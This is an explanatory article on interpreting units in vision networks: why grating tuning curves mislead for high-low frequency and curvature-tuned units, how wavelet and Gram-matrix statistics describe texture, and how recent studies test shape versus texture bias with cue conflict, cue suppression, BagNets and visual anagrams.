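Neuroscientists test cells in the visual cortex with simple patterns. The same tests work on a network, where responses contain no noise and the experimenter can show as many patterns as desired. In the earliest layers, gratings usually show clearly what a unit responds to. About a third of the way into a network, however, some units take two frequencies and a direction to describe, and others are most simply described by the curvature of an outline.

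### Measuring a tuning curve

A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one property of the stimulus. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, measured frequency tuning for the convolutional channels of eight networks, among them AlexNet and three ResNets. Their gratings filled the whole 224-pixel image and came in 25 frequencies (from 4.48 to 112 cycles per image, in equal steps), 15 orientations and 4 phases, or 1,500 gratings in all. If r is the channel's response at position p of its feature map, the tuning curve is

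T(f) = average of r(p; f, θ, φ) over all positions p, orientations θ and phases φ.

The preferred frequency is the one with the highest T. The bandwidth is the width at half height of a Gaussian fitted to the curve on a logarithmic frequency axis, expressed relative to the preferred frequency.

Averaging over phase makes the result independent of where the stripes fall. Averaging over orientation leaves one curve per channel, but a channel that responds only to vertical stripes can then have the same curve as one that responds to all orientations. The lowest two test frequencies are an octave apart and the highest two less than a tenth of an octave, so the method is least precise for channels that prefer coarse patterns. For example, a channel that prefers 2 cycles per image may well be measured as preferring 4.48.

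Jang and Tong trained each network in three ways: on clear photographs only, on mostly clear photographs with some light blur, and on equal shares of five blur levels, from none to a Gaussian with σ = 8 pixels. The strongest blur removes more than half the amplitude at frequencies above about 6 cycles per image. Channels in networks trained only on clear images preferred much higher frequencies than those in networks trained on all five blur levels, and training with light blur gave intermediate values. Training with blur also widened the tuning in most networks, particularly in the middle layers, and made their decisions depend more on shape. These are older convolutional networks, but the result shows that a preferred frequency depends on the training images as well as the architecture. It doesn't show what the channels detect, since a layer's average preference can fall by an octave whether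 its units respond to stripes or to dog ears.

Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018), in *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, avoided averaging over orientation by using concentric rings, which contain every orientation at once. They scored each channel by how steeply its mean response a(f) changes at the frequencies that people see best:

μ = Σ CSF(f) · |da/df|, summed over f,

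where CSF is the contrast sensitivity function, a measure of how little contrast people need to see a grating of each frequency. They multiplied this by a second score for orientation selectivity. Channels with a high product predicted human judgements of image quality better than channels with a low one, so grating responses do carry useful information about a channel. Rings have a drawback for deeper units, though, because they are curved, and a unit that responds to curves may prefer a ring size for reasons unrelated to frequency.

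A newer test covers larger models but measures something else. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, tested 45 image encoders, mostly from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images for many later uses. They showed each encoder a Gabor patch or a field of band-limited noise (random texture confined to a narrow range of frequencies) and then a plain grey field. They took all the output features for each image as one long vector, F_T for the pattern and F_R for the grey field, and measured the angle between them:

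S = (1/π) arccos( F_T · F_R / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖) ).

A value of 0 means that the encoder does not distinguish the pattern from grey. People are most sensitive at 2 to 4 cycles per degree, which is about 7 to 15 cycles per image in this set-up. None of the encoders reproduced the human curve, but DINOv2, trained without labels, and the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion were, like people, more sensitive to middle frequencies than to low or high ones. OpenCLIP, trained to match images with captions, and SAM-2, trained to outline objects, responded very unevenly across frequencies.

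The models agreed better with human data for patterns well above the threshold of visibility. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP came close to the human results on masking, in which one pattern makes a similar one harder to see, and roughly matched the human tendency to judge strong contrasts as equal across frequencies. All of these results concern the whole vector. OpenCLIP's uneven curve could come from thousands of units with smooth but different tuning, so it is not evidence that individual units lack frequency tuning.

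### Units that compare two frequencies

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes 15 units about a third of the way through InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014. Each responds when one side of its receptive field (the part of the image that can affect it) contains a fine pattern and the other side a coarse or smooth one.

Schubert and colleagues give three kinds of evidence for this description. First, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise a unit's response as far as possible. The resulting images always had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Second, the photographs that one unit responded to most strongly included a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background and a music player's brushed metal next to its shiny screen. The unit responded to a change of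 frequency whether or not an object ended there. Third, they built artificial images with a different frequency on each side of a dividing line, then rotated the line and varied the ratio of the frequencies. Each unit responded over a limited range of directions, and together the units covered the full circle.

The weights show how the network builds these units. Most of the strong connections from an earlier layer come from two groups of units, and the same two groups supply all the detectors. To check this, Schubert and colleagues approximated the weights w from input unit i at filter position p by a sum of two terms:

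w(i, p) ≈ h(i) s_H(p) + l(i) s_L(p).

The vectors h and l are fixed mixtures of input units with no negative entries, and s_H and s_L are spatial patterns that can take either sign. Tests with uniform patterns showed that h responds to high frequencies and l to low ones, largely regardless of orientation. The pattern s_H is positive on the side where the detector responds more strongly to fine detail and negative on the other side, while s_L is nearly the opposite of s_H. The same analysis gave similar mixtures in networks that, unlike InceptionV1, don't pass these connections through a step with few channels. Such a step might by itself favour two distinct groups.

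This wiring explains why a grating test fails. Let H and L be the responses of the two mixtures. A grating that fills the image makes both of them constant across positions, so the detector's input is

H · Σ s_H(p) + L · Σ s_L(p).

If the positive and negative weights balance, the unit's input is zero at every frequency. In a real unit they balance only approximately, so the tuning curve may have a small peak, but the peak's position reflects the remaining imbalance, not what the unit detects. The same unit can still respond strongly to two gratings side by side, one fine and one coarse.

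The amplitudes of all the frequencies together are not enough to describe the detector either. Rotating an image by 180 degrees swaps its fine and coarse halves but leaves every Fourier amplitude unchanged, so the image that activates a detector most can have the same amplitudes as one of those that activate it least. The description has to include both frequencies and the direction from one to the other. That direction can take any value through 360 degrees, whereas a grating's orientation repeats after 180. Even this description leaves out colour, since the high-frequency mixture also responds slightly to bright green and magenta.

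Frequency is already less prominent one layer later. Of the 20 units that receive the strongest connections from the detectors, eight help detect boundaries, and the later units often respond the same way whichever side has the finer detail. One of them responds to vertical boundaries by combining the frequency change with brightness edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines. Because frequency is only one of several cues, "vertical boundary" describes this unit better than any list of frequencies.

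Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also found some candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes instead of objects.

### Blur-selective units in AlexNet

Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, found much the same kind of unit while looking for blur selectivity in AlexNet. Earlier recordings had shown that some cells in V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual cortex, respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. Entezari and Bair tested the network with 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur, from none to a Gaussian with σ = 32 pixels. Under their strict criterion, a unit was blur-selective if its strongest response came at an intermediate blur and its average response at that blur exceeded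 every response to the sharpest and the blurriest shapes. With small shapes, 2.7% of units in the second convolutional layer met this criterion, as did 11% in the third and 9% in the fourth.

Entezari and Bair then searched 50,000 photographs for the image patches that most excited or suppressed each unit. The clearest example in the second layer responds to out-of-focus regions across its whole receptive field and is suppressed by regular fine texture. A low-pass preference describes most of this behavior. Another unit in that layer responds to a blurred region at the lower left next to fine texture at the upper right, and the reverse arrangement suppresses it. They call such units blur-contrast boundary units.

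Their shape test missed most of these boundary units, because blurring a shape raises the response on one side of the receptive field and lowers it on the other. They looked through the preferred patches of all 256 units in the second layer and subjectively judged 36 (14%) to be mainly of this type and another 16 to be partly so. Schubert and colleagues found their detectors in the same layer of AlexNet by a different method, so it is unlikely that either group mistook noise for a pattern.

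"Blur-selective" means something different in the deepest layer, because each unit there stands for one of 1,000 categories. Thirty-six of these units met the strict criterion, including those for axolotls, Shetland sheepdogs, Granny Smith apples and stage lights. The categories all have some connection with softness, which can come from smooth skin, fur, shading on a round surface or glare. All 36 units prefer low frequencies, so that preference doesn't distinguish them from one another.

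### Curvature at an angle

Curves are a familiar type of feature in trained networks (researchers have also found them with sparse autoencoders), and frequency is an awkward way to describe them. In the curvature model that Pospisil and colleagues fitted to AlexNet, each unit has a preferred curvature μ_c and a preferred angle μ_a, each with a tolerance σ. A point on the outline with curvature c at angle a scores

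exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²).

The best example in the network, a unit in the second-to-last layer, prefers a slight concavity near the top of a shape, with a preferred angle μ_a of 112 degrees and a tuning width σ_a of 44 degrees. The model's predictions correlated with the unit's responses at about 0.77. In the model, a concavity 44 degrees from the preferred angle scores 0.61 of the maximum, and one on the opposite side of the shape scores almost zero. Among photographs, starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears drove the unit most strongly.

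Turning a shape upside down moves the concavity to the opposite side but doesn't change any Fourier amplitudes, so a model based on amplitudes predicts the same response. Pospisil and colleagues mention a model of V4 with this defect. It uses Fourier power and tolerates shifts in position, but it can't explain curvature tuning because it is insensitive to phase. Including the phases would restore the missing information, but they change whenever the object moves, whereas the curvatures and angles stay the same and this unit's pattern of responses stays nearly the same.

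However, a good fit to the curvature model does not prove that a unit detects curvature. The second-layer unit whose responses correlated with the model at 0.78 seemed to prefer a sharp point at the upper left. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum overall, but its responses to the individual shapes were almost uncorrelated with those at the centre. Photographs showed that the unit responds to lines at one orientation, and shapes with a point at the upper left happen to have long contours in that direction. A Gabor-like description therefore fits this unit better, and the curvature fit was a by-product of the test shapes.

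In the third to fifth convolutional layers, the preferred photographs more often showed parts of object outlines, such as the lower edge of a pale dog's paw or the upward points of wolf ears and steeples. Training also matters, since in a network with random weights only 14% of units correlated with the curvature model above 0.5, and none correlated as strongly as the trained network's best units.

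### Why a weak or broad response says little

Simple patterns excite deep units weakly. For the ten units in each layer that best matched the curvature model and tolerated shifts, Pospisil and colleagues compared the strongest response to any of 50,000 photographs with the strongest response to any test shape. The response to the photograph was about 2 times as large in the second to fourth layers, 4 to 5 times in the sixth and seventh, and more than 8 times in the last. Averaging over all units, Entezari and Bair found that shapes evoked less than 10% of the maximum response to photographs in the last two layers. Gratings lack even a closed outline, so there is little reason to expect them to excite these units more than shapes do.

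A unit can depend on a frequency band without responding to gratings, so a grating test can miss the dependence. Suppose a unit responds to a fine texture inside a round outline, and its output is max(0, t + o − 1.5), where t and o are the strengths of the texture and outline, each between 0 and 1. A grating can supply t = 1 but no outline, so the output is zero. When both are at full strength, the output is 0.5, and removing the texture's frequency band returns it to zero.

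The opposite mistake is to infer a preference from a meaningless response. The highest point of a tuning curve always gives a preferred value, even if none of the stimuli suit the unit. For example, one second-layer unit in Entezari and Bair's study detects a boundary between a bright greenish region and a dark reddish one. The shapes used to test it were grey, and it responded negatively to all of them at every blur level except the highest, σ = 32 pixels. At that level, very little was left to suppress the unit, so its responses hovered around zero. Its tuning curve therefore peaked at σ = 32 pixels, which could be mistaken for a preference for extreme blur.

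Broad tuning is also ambiguous. A unit with a wide tuning curve may be tuned to many frequencies, or it may respond weakly to fragments of edge that gratings of many frequencies contain. Comparing the curve's peak with the unit's strongest response to photographs helps to separate the two cases, because if the peak is only a few per cent of that response, the curve describes only a minor part of what the unit does.

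### Receptive fields and two meanings of scale

One clear measure of a deep unit's scale is its theoretical receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it. Its size depends only on the architecture. Each layer with filters k points wide adds (k − 1)·S pixels to the width, where S is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring points on the grid it reads. In AlexNet, the first layer covers 11 pixels. Pooling over 3 points spaced 4 pixels apart adds 8, and the second layer's 5-point filters, reading a grid with a spacing of 8 pixels, add 32, for a total of 51. Continuing in this way gives the widths below for an input 227 pixels wide.

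| AlexNet convolutional layer | Theoretical receptive field | Share of image width | Frequency with one cycle across the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 pixels | 5% | 21 cycles per image |
| Second | 51 pixels | 22% | 4.5 |
| Third | 99 pixels | 44% | 2.3 |
| Fourth | 131 pixels | 58% | 1.7 |
| Fifth | 163 pixels | 72% | 1.4 |

The effective receptive field, the region that noticeably influences the response, is usually smaller than the theoretical one because pixels near the centre reach the unit by many more routes through the network than pixels at the edge. For n layers of 3-point filters with equal weights and no downsampling, the theoretical width is 2n + 1 pixels, but the distribution of influence across pixels approaches a Gaussian with σ = √(2n/3). With 24 layers, the theoretical field is 49 pixels wide, but more than 95% of the influence comes from the central 17. Trained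 weights are not equal, and rectification makes the influence depend on the image, so a real unit's effective field has to be measured. Pospisil and colleagues did something similar by moving their shapes across the image. Responses in the second layer fell off away from the centre, while those in the second-to-last layer stayed high across the middle of the image.

Van Noord and Postma argue that growing receptive fields tie the recognition of a pattern to its extent, and so to a particular stage of the network. This holds for a pattern's extent, but not for how fine the pattern is. One blur-selective unit in AlexNet's third layer prefers large areas of fur. It responds to a region up to 99 pixels wide, but the hairs in that region may be only a few pixels apart. A single "scale" for this unit could describe the width of the region or the spacing of the hairs, but not both. The receptive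 field's width only sets an upper limit on the size of the structures the unit can respond to.

### Cycles per image or cycles per object

When an object changes size in the image, a unit's preferred frequency could stay fixed in either cycles per image or cycles per object. Van Noord and Postma note that standard convolutional networks typically don't develop filters that ignore scale, and need additional filters to detect the same feature at other sizes.

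Lim, Inagaki and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of convolutional neural networks reveals the computational properties*, measured this directly in small networks trained to recognise seven facial expressions. They were interested in the brain, where cells late in the cortical pathway are tuned to cycles per object, while many in the amygdala are tuned to frequency on the retina. The basic network had two convolutional layers, fixed first-layer filters with a circular centre and surround, and wide pooling. In other versions, they added layers, replaced the circular filters with Gabors, narrowed the pooling, or combined these changes. They trained 20 copies of each version on faces of seven sizes.

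For the test, they filtered faces into bands centred on 61 frequencies from 1 to 64 cycles per face and presented them 198 and 99 pixels wide. For each unit in the last layer before the output, they found the best frequency at each size, in cycles per face, and computed

shift = log₂(best frequency for the large face / best frequency for the small face).

A shift of 1 means that the unit's preferred frequency stays fixed in cycles per image when the face changes size, and a shift of 0 means that it stays fixed in cycles per face. Suppose a unit prefers 16 cycles per face for the large face, which is about 18 cycles per image. With a shift of 1, it prefers 8 cycles per face for the small face, which is still about 18 per image. With a shift of 0, it still prefers 16 cycles per face, which is now 37 per image.

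| Version of the network | Most common shift | Accuracy on new faces |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.14 and 0.91 | 51% |
| Narrower pooling | 0.85 | 55% |
| Gabor filters | 0.51 | 64% |
| Added layers | 0.32 | 69% |
| Narrower pooling and Gabor filters | 0.56 | 69% |
| Narrower pooling and added layers | 0.20 | 69% |
| Gabor filters and added layers | 0.52 | 75% |
| All three changes | 0.44 | 77% |

The basic network had two main groups of units: those that preferred low frequencies, which were mostly tuned to cycles per face, and those that preferred high frequencies, which were mostly tuned to cycles per image. The method may partly explain this division. A unit that prefers less than 2 cycles per face for the large face would need to prefer less than 1 for the small face to show a shift of 1, and the test did not go below 1. Lim and colleagues excluded units whose best frequency lay at the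 end of the range, so such units could not appear in the results. They excluded 46% of the basic network's units, half of them because they were not sensitive to frequency.

Adding layers moved the typical unit towards cycles per face, but good performance did not require a shift close to 0. The most accurate version had a typical shift of 0.44, and the version closest to 0 was eight percentage points less accurate.

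One preferred frequency in cycles per image is enough to describe a unit with a shift of 1, and anyone can check it against the image's spectrum. A single number in cycles per object is enough for a unit with a shift of 0, but using it requires knowing which object is in view and how large it is, which the image's spectrum does not show. Most units in the more accurate networks were in between. At a shift of 0.44, halving the size of the face lowers the preferred frequency by a factor of 1.36 in cycles per face and raises it by a factor of 1.47 in cycles per image. Describing such a unit requires its preferred frequency at a stated size and a rule for how that frequency changes with size. Lim and colleagues tested only isolated faces on plain grey, at two sizes an octave apart, so it is not known whether the same rule would hold over a wider range of sizes or for other objects.

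## Texture as a set of wavelet and network statistics

Gravel, fur and woven cloth consist of similar elements repeated over a region, often with some randomness in their position, size and orientation. No single element's size or place matters, so a description can average over position and lose very little. The statistics of such a pattern are the same everywhere, a property mathematicians call stationarity. This makes texture the visual feature best suited to a description in terms of frequency and scale, but the power spectrum (the squared amplitude at each frequency) is still not enough to describe it.

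In 1962 the vision scientist Béla Julesz proposed that two textures look alike at a glance if they have the same joint statistics for groups of N pixels. He and his colleagues later suggested that pairs were enough, which would mean that little more than the power spectrum was needed. They then refuted this by constructing textures that had the same statistics for pairs and even triples of pixels but were easy to tell apart.

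### The wavelet model

*A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* (Portilla and Simoncelli, 2000) kept Julesz's idea but took the statistics mainly from wavelets. The model splits a greyscale image into four scales, an octave apart, and four orientations, and keeps the remaining finest and coarsest detail separately. As in the scattering transform, the wavelets are complex, so each coefficient has a magnitude and a phase. The model describes any texture with 710 numbers in four groups.

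| Group | Numbers | What it records | What suffers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness values | 17 | Mean, spread, asymmetry and range of the pixels, with similar measures for blurred versions | The proportions of light and dark |
| Raw correlations | 125 | How each blurred version correlates with copies of itself shifted by up to 3 grid points | Periodic and long-range structure |
| Magnitude correlations | 472 | Whether strong responses occur together at neighbouring positions, orientations and scales | The arrangement of contrast along lines and edges |
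| Phase across scales | 96 | How the phases at one scale line up with those at the next | Shading, shadows and the impression of depth |

To test the list of statistics, Portilla and Simoncelli adjusted white noise scale by scale, over about 50 rounds, until its statistics matched those of an example texture. The result has the same statistics but a new layout, so if it looks like a different texture, the list is almost certainly missing something. They also left out each group of statistics in turn, and for every group they found textures that came out wrong without it.

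The raw correlations are a compressed form of the power spectrum, since the spectrum is their Fourier transform. Matching them gives roughly the right contrast at each frequency and orientation, but this is not enough to reproduce many natural textures. The magnitude correlations supply much of the missing information. Suppose two diagonal patterns each cover half an image, with magnitude 1 where they are present and 0 elsewhere. If they cover the same half, as in cross-hatching, the average product of their magnitudes is 0.5. If they alternate, as in a herringbone weave, it is 0. The average power in each band is the same in both cases, so only a statistic that compares the bands can distinguish them. Correlating the raw coefficients would often miss the difference, because their signs vary with phase and the products cancel.

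Magnitude correlations also account for one of Julesz's counterexamples, a pair of textures with identical statistics up to triples of pixels. The two textures differed most in these correlations, and the model reproduced the appearance of both. It also reproduced another pair with identical raw correlations, and therefore identical power spectra.

The phase statistic requires one extra step. Near an edge or line, phase changes with distance, and it changes twice as fast at one scale as at the next coarser one. If the phases at the feature itself are φ_f (fine) and φ_c (coarse), then at a distance d they are φ_f + 2ωd and φ_c + ωd, where ω is the coarse wavelet's frequency. Doubling the coarse phase and subtracting the fine one gives

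2(φ_c + ωd) − (φ_f + 2ωd) = 2φ_c − φ_f,

which no longer depends on d. A bright line has phase 0 at every scale, so the result is 0. A dark line gives π, and the two kinds of edge give π/2 and −π/2. The model averages this relation over the image, weighted by the strength of the responses, and so distinguishes textures made of lines from textures made of edges.

Averaging also makes some borders look like thin lines when the model synthesises a mosaic of grey polygons. Edges from dark to light are as common in the mosaic as edges from light to dark, so their contributions cancel. The model turns straight bars of mixed orientations into curved segments, and most of its ellipses fail to close. Given a photograph of a face, it produces plausible local structure in a disorganised arrangement, as one would expect from a description that discards position. This loss of position limits the approach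 for objects.

### Correlations between network channels

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the wavelets with the channels of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. Let F_ik be the response of channel i at position k in some layer. The texture description for that layer is the Gram matrix, with entries

G_ij = Σ F_ik F_jk, summed over positions k.

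A large entry means that channels i and j tend to respond strongly at the same places. The matrix does not record where those places are. For synthesis, Gatys and colleagues again start from white noise, and change the pixels by gradient descent until the Gram matrices Ĝ of the new image match those of the example. For a layer with N channels and M positions, the mismatch is

E = (1 / 4N²M²) Σ (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)², summed over i and j,

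and the total is a weighted sum over layers.

The role of the nonlinear step becomes clear if one removes it. Suppose that the channels were purely linear filters with spectra ĝ_i, applied to a grey image with spectrum x̂. Ignoring the borders, a sum over positions equals a sum over frequencies up to a constant, so

G_ij ∝ Σ ĝ_i(ω) ĝ_j(ω)* |x̂(ω)|², summed over frequencies ω,

where the star marks the complex conjugate. The phases of the image have dropped out. However many linear filters one used, their Gram matrix would contain only weighted sums of the power spectrum. Rectification is what makes the matrix depend on anything more. In line with this, matching only VGG-19's first layer, which rectifies once, produced images not far from noise with a matched spectrum. Adding later layers reproduced structure of increasing size, and with all layers up to the fourth pooling layer many results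 were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

Gatys and colleagues judged their textures substantially better than those of the wavelet model for the same source images. This is probably because a deep channel can respond to a whole pebble or a knot in a weave, whereas the wavelet model compares only pairs of coefficients and has no measure for a closed outline or the end of a line. The full network description is less compact, with about 852,000 numbers, although a version with about 10,000 looked nearly as good. It is also much harder to interpret, because one cannot read a scale or orientation from a Gram entry between two deep channels.

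The older wavelet model handles very regular patterns better than the Gram matrix model. Gatys and colleagues report failures of the Gram matrix model on such patterns, including brick walls. The Gram matrix compares channels only at the same position, so it captures only regularities that fit within a receptive field. The wavelet model explicitly compares positions at several scales, and it reproduces periodic patterns well. *Texture Mixing by Interpolating Deep Statistics via Gaussian Models* (2018) likewise found that Gram matrices failed on textures with long-range structure, while two matrices designed to capture such correlations succeeded.

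How much the training matters is less clear. When Gatys and colleagues gave VGG-19 random weights, synthesis failed, and they concluded that learned filters are crucial. But *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) obtained good textures from a single layer of random filters. One version used filters of eight sizes, from 3 to 55 pixels wide. A good texture model therefore does not always need learned features, and a wide range of filter sizes may partly replace them.

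The Gram matrices also contain much information about objects. A linear classifier that used only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 88.6% for the whole network. This doesn't mean that objects are textures, because the deep channels may already respond to object parts, in which case knowing which parts occur together would often be enough to name the object.

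Statistics that synthesize textures well may not group them as people do. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) computed Gram matrices from 12 convolutional networks for 5,640 images in 47 classes that people had labelled with words such as "striped" and "bumpy". They sorted the matrices into 47 clusters by distance and measured how much information an image's cluster gave about its class. A perfect match would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits, but the best layers reached only about 2.7 bits. Networks that better predicted brain responses and human object recognition did not match the classes more closely. Because the measure relies on distances between matrices, a trained classifier might extract more information. Some of the mismatch may also come from the labels, since "striped" covers stripes of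 any width and direction, which have different Gram matrices.

### The cue-conflict test

Gram matrices also made it possible to give an object the texture of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used this method, known as style transfer, to combine the content of one photograph with the texture statistics of another. In their best-known example, a cat with elephant skin, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and showed them to people and networks. Shape bias is

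n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where the two counts are the answers that matched the shape and the texture. Answers that matched neither do not count.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The preference for texture therefore came more from the training images than from the architecture.

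Two recent studies dispute the view, held by many researchers for several years, that these numbers reflect a general fact about convolutional networks. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the transferred textures carry colour and fragments of outline, and that they fill the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) objects to the ratio itself, because a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A rise in the score may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at identifying textures. The paper also reports that people agreed poorly about which textures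 the images contained.

Both criticisms of the images arise because style transfer treats everything the Gram matrices capture as texture, including short contours and arrangements of parts within a receptive field. A network that relies on these contours is using what most people would call local shape, but the test counts its decision as based on texture.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore avoided conflicts and measured how much accuracy remained when they weakened one cue. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global shape, and did the same with a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels mainly where their values are similar and so smooths surfaces while preserving strong edges. They removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty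 people and twelve networks classified 800 images in 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original images, for people and six of the networks.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
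| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The comparison between networks is convincing because every network received the same images. The comparison between shape and texture is harder to interpret because the two were suppressed by different amounts. In their checks on ImageNet photographs, the bilateral filter at nearly the same setting left about 52% of the measured texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the measured shape, so it isn't surprising that the shuffle reduced performance more. The shuffle also adds artificial edges and breaks up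 any texture whose elements are larger than its squares, which are about 37 pixels wide. The results refute the claim that these networks depend on texture alone, but they don't establish whether shape or texture matters more when both are suppressed equally.

Kim and colleagues instead chose ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, and made images that isolate the relevant cue. For each image they recorded the rank r of the correct answer among all the network's outputs. Sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, so a correct first guess counts as 1 and a correct second guess as ½. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. For an ordinary ResNet-50 this was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.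 A weakness of the method is that shape and texture come from different categories, so a network that is better at recognising strawberries than clocks appears to prefer texture.

The two studies' results agree more closely for recent models than for old ones. In the suppression test, CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, was the network closest to people. In Kim and colleagues' test, its open counterpart OpenCLIP and the self-supervised DINOv2 both preferred shape. These are image encoders, and the multimodal chat systems of 2026 may not behave the same way.

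### Why texture is not high frequency

Texture cannot be defined as the high frequencies of an image, or shape as the low ones, though discussions of texture bias often treat them this way. Burgert and colleagues include "high-frequency local variations" in their definition of texture, and one of their two texture measures is the energy at high frequencies. The association is partly reasonable, because the markings on an object are usually finer than its outline. Shape bias also correlates across networks with sensitivity to particular frequency bands.

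Geirhos and colleagues define texture by stationary statistics, and Kim and colleagues define it by repetition across patches of different sizes. Neither definition depends on a particular frequency. In a 224-pixel photograph, a wall with bricks 56 pixels long repeats at 4 cycles per image. If the photographer steps closer and the bricks double in length, the frequency drops to 2 cycles per image, but the wall is still a texture. The wavelet model records correlations at all its scales. Its raw correlations describe low frequencies in the most detail, and leaving them out damages textures with long-range regularity.

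Shape also needs high frequencies wherever an outline is sharp. If a black silhouette on white fills half of a row of pixels, the brightness along that row is the sum of a constant and gratings at 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on cycles per image, with amplitudes proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. The high frequencies are weak, but together they locate the edge precisely. With an upper limit of 7 cycles per image, the transition from black to white spreads over about 32 pixels. With a limit of 56 cycles, it spreads over about 4. An hourglass may still be recognisable when blurred to 7 cycles per image, but a bicycle would lose its spokes, which are part of its shape.

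Burgert and colleagues' own measurements illustrate the problem. A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels reduced measured texture to 35% of its original value and measured shape to 66%. The bilateral filter, which gave the best compromise, is not a frequency filter, because its effect at each position depends on whether the neighbouring pixels are similar. The 6 by 6 shuffle is even clearer evidence, since it left the measured high-frequency energy unchanged while destroying most of the shape.

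A result from Geirhos and colleagues also counts against equating shape with low frequency. Their network with 81% shape bias withstood almost every kind of image distortion better than the ordinary ResNet-50. The exception was low-pass filtering, which harmed it more. If using shape meant using low frequencies, low-pass filtering should have harmed it less. They suggest that unusually strong high frequencies in the paintings used for training may explain this weakness, but that would also be consistent with a network learning shape from high frequencies.

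### Classifying from small patches

How far can a network get with local content alone? Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a family of networks, the BagNets, to find out. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions, so that no feature depends on more than a small square of the image. If h(p) is the vector of 2,048 features computed from patch p, the score for category c is

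s_c = average over all patches of w_c · h(p),

where w_c is a learned vector of weights (omitting a constant). The patches can overlap, and the network can learn any function of what is inside one. It cannot use the relative positions of two patches, because the average would be the same in any order.

With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNet matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 80.5%. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it came close to 87.6%. The strongest evidence for a tench, a large fish, often came from patches showing fingers in front of a greenish background, since anglers like to hold up their catch. This content is local, but it is hardly texture in the ordinary sense. It isn't purely high-frequency either, because frequencies below about 13 cycles per image still affect the brightness and shading of a 17-pixel patch, even though they do not complete a cycle within it.

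Ordinary networks may use more than local evidence, even though local evidence is sufficient. Brendel and Bethge report several similarities between ordinary networks and BagNets. VGG-16 still had 79.4% accuracy on images scrambled by Gram-matrix synthesis, compared with 90.1% on the originals, although people found the scrambled images much harder. Covering separate parts of an image affected VGG-16 almost additively when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart, as a BagNet would predict. Distant parts interacted more strongly in deeper and more accurate networks, so the best models of 2019 already resembled BagNets less.

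### The same pieces in a different order

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more direct test. Each pair of images uses the same 16 square pieces in two arrangements, which might show a wolf and an elephant, for example. An image generator produces each pair by removing noise step by step. At every step it estimates the noise for both arrangements, puts the two estimates into the same order and combines them, so each piece gradually comes to fit both pictures.

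A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, random guessing succeeds for 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

| Model | Training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 23.6% |
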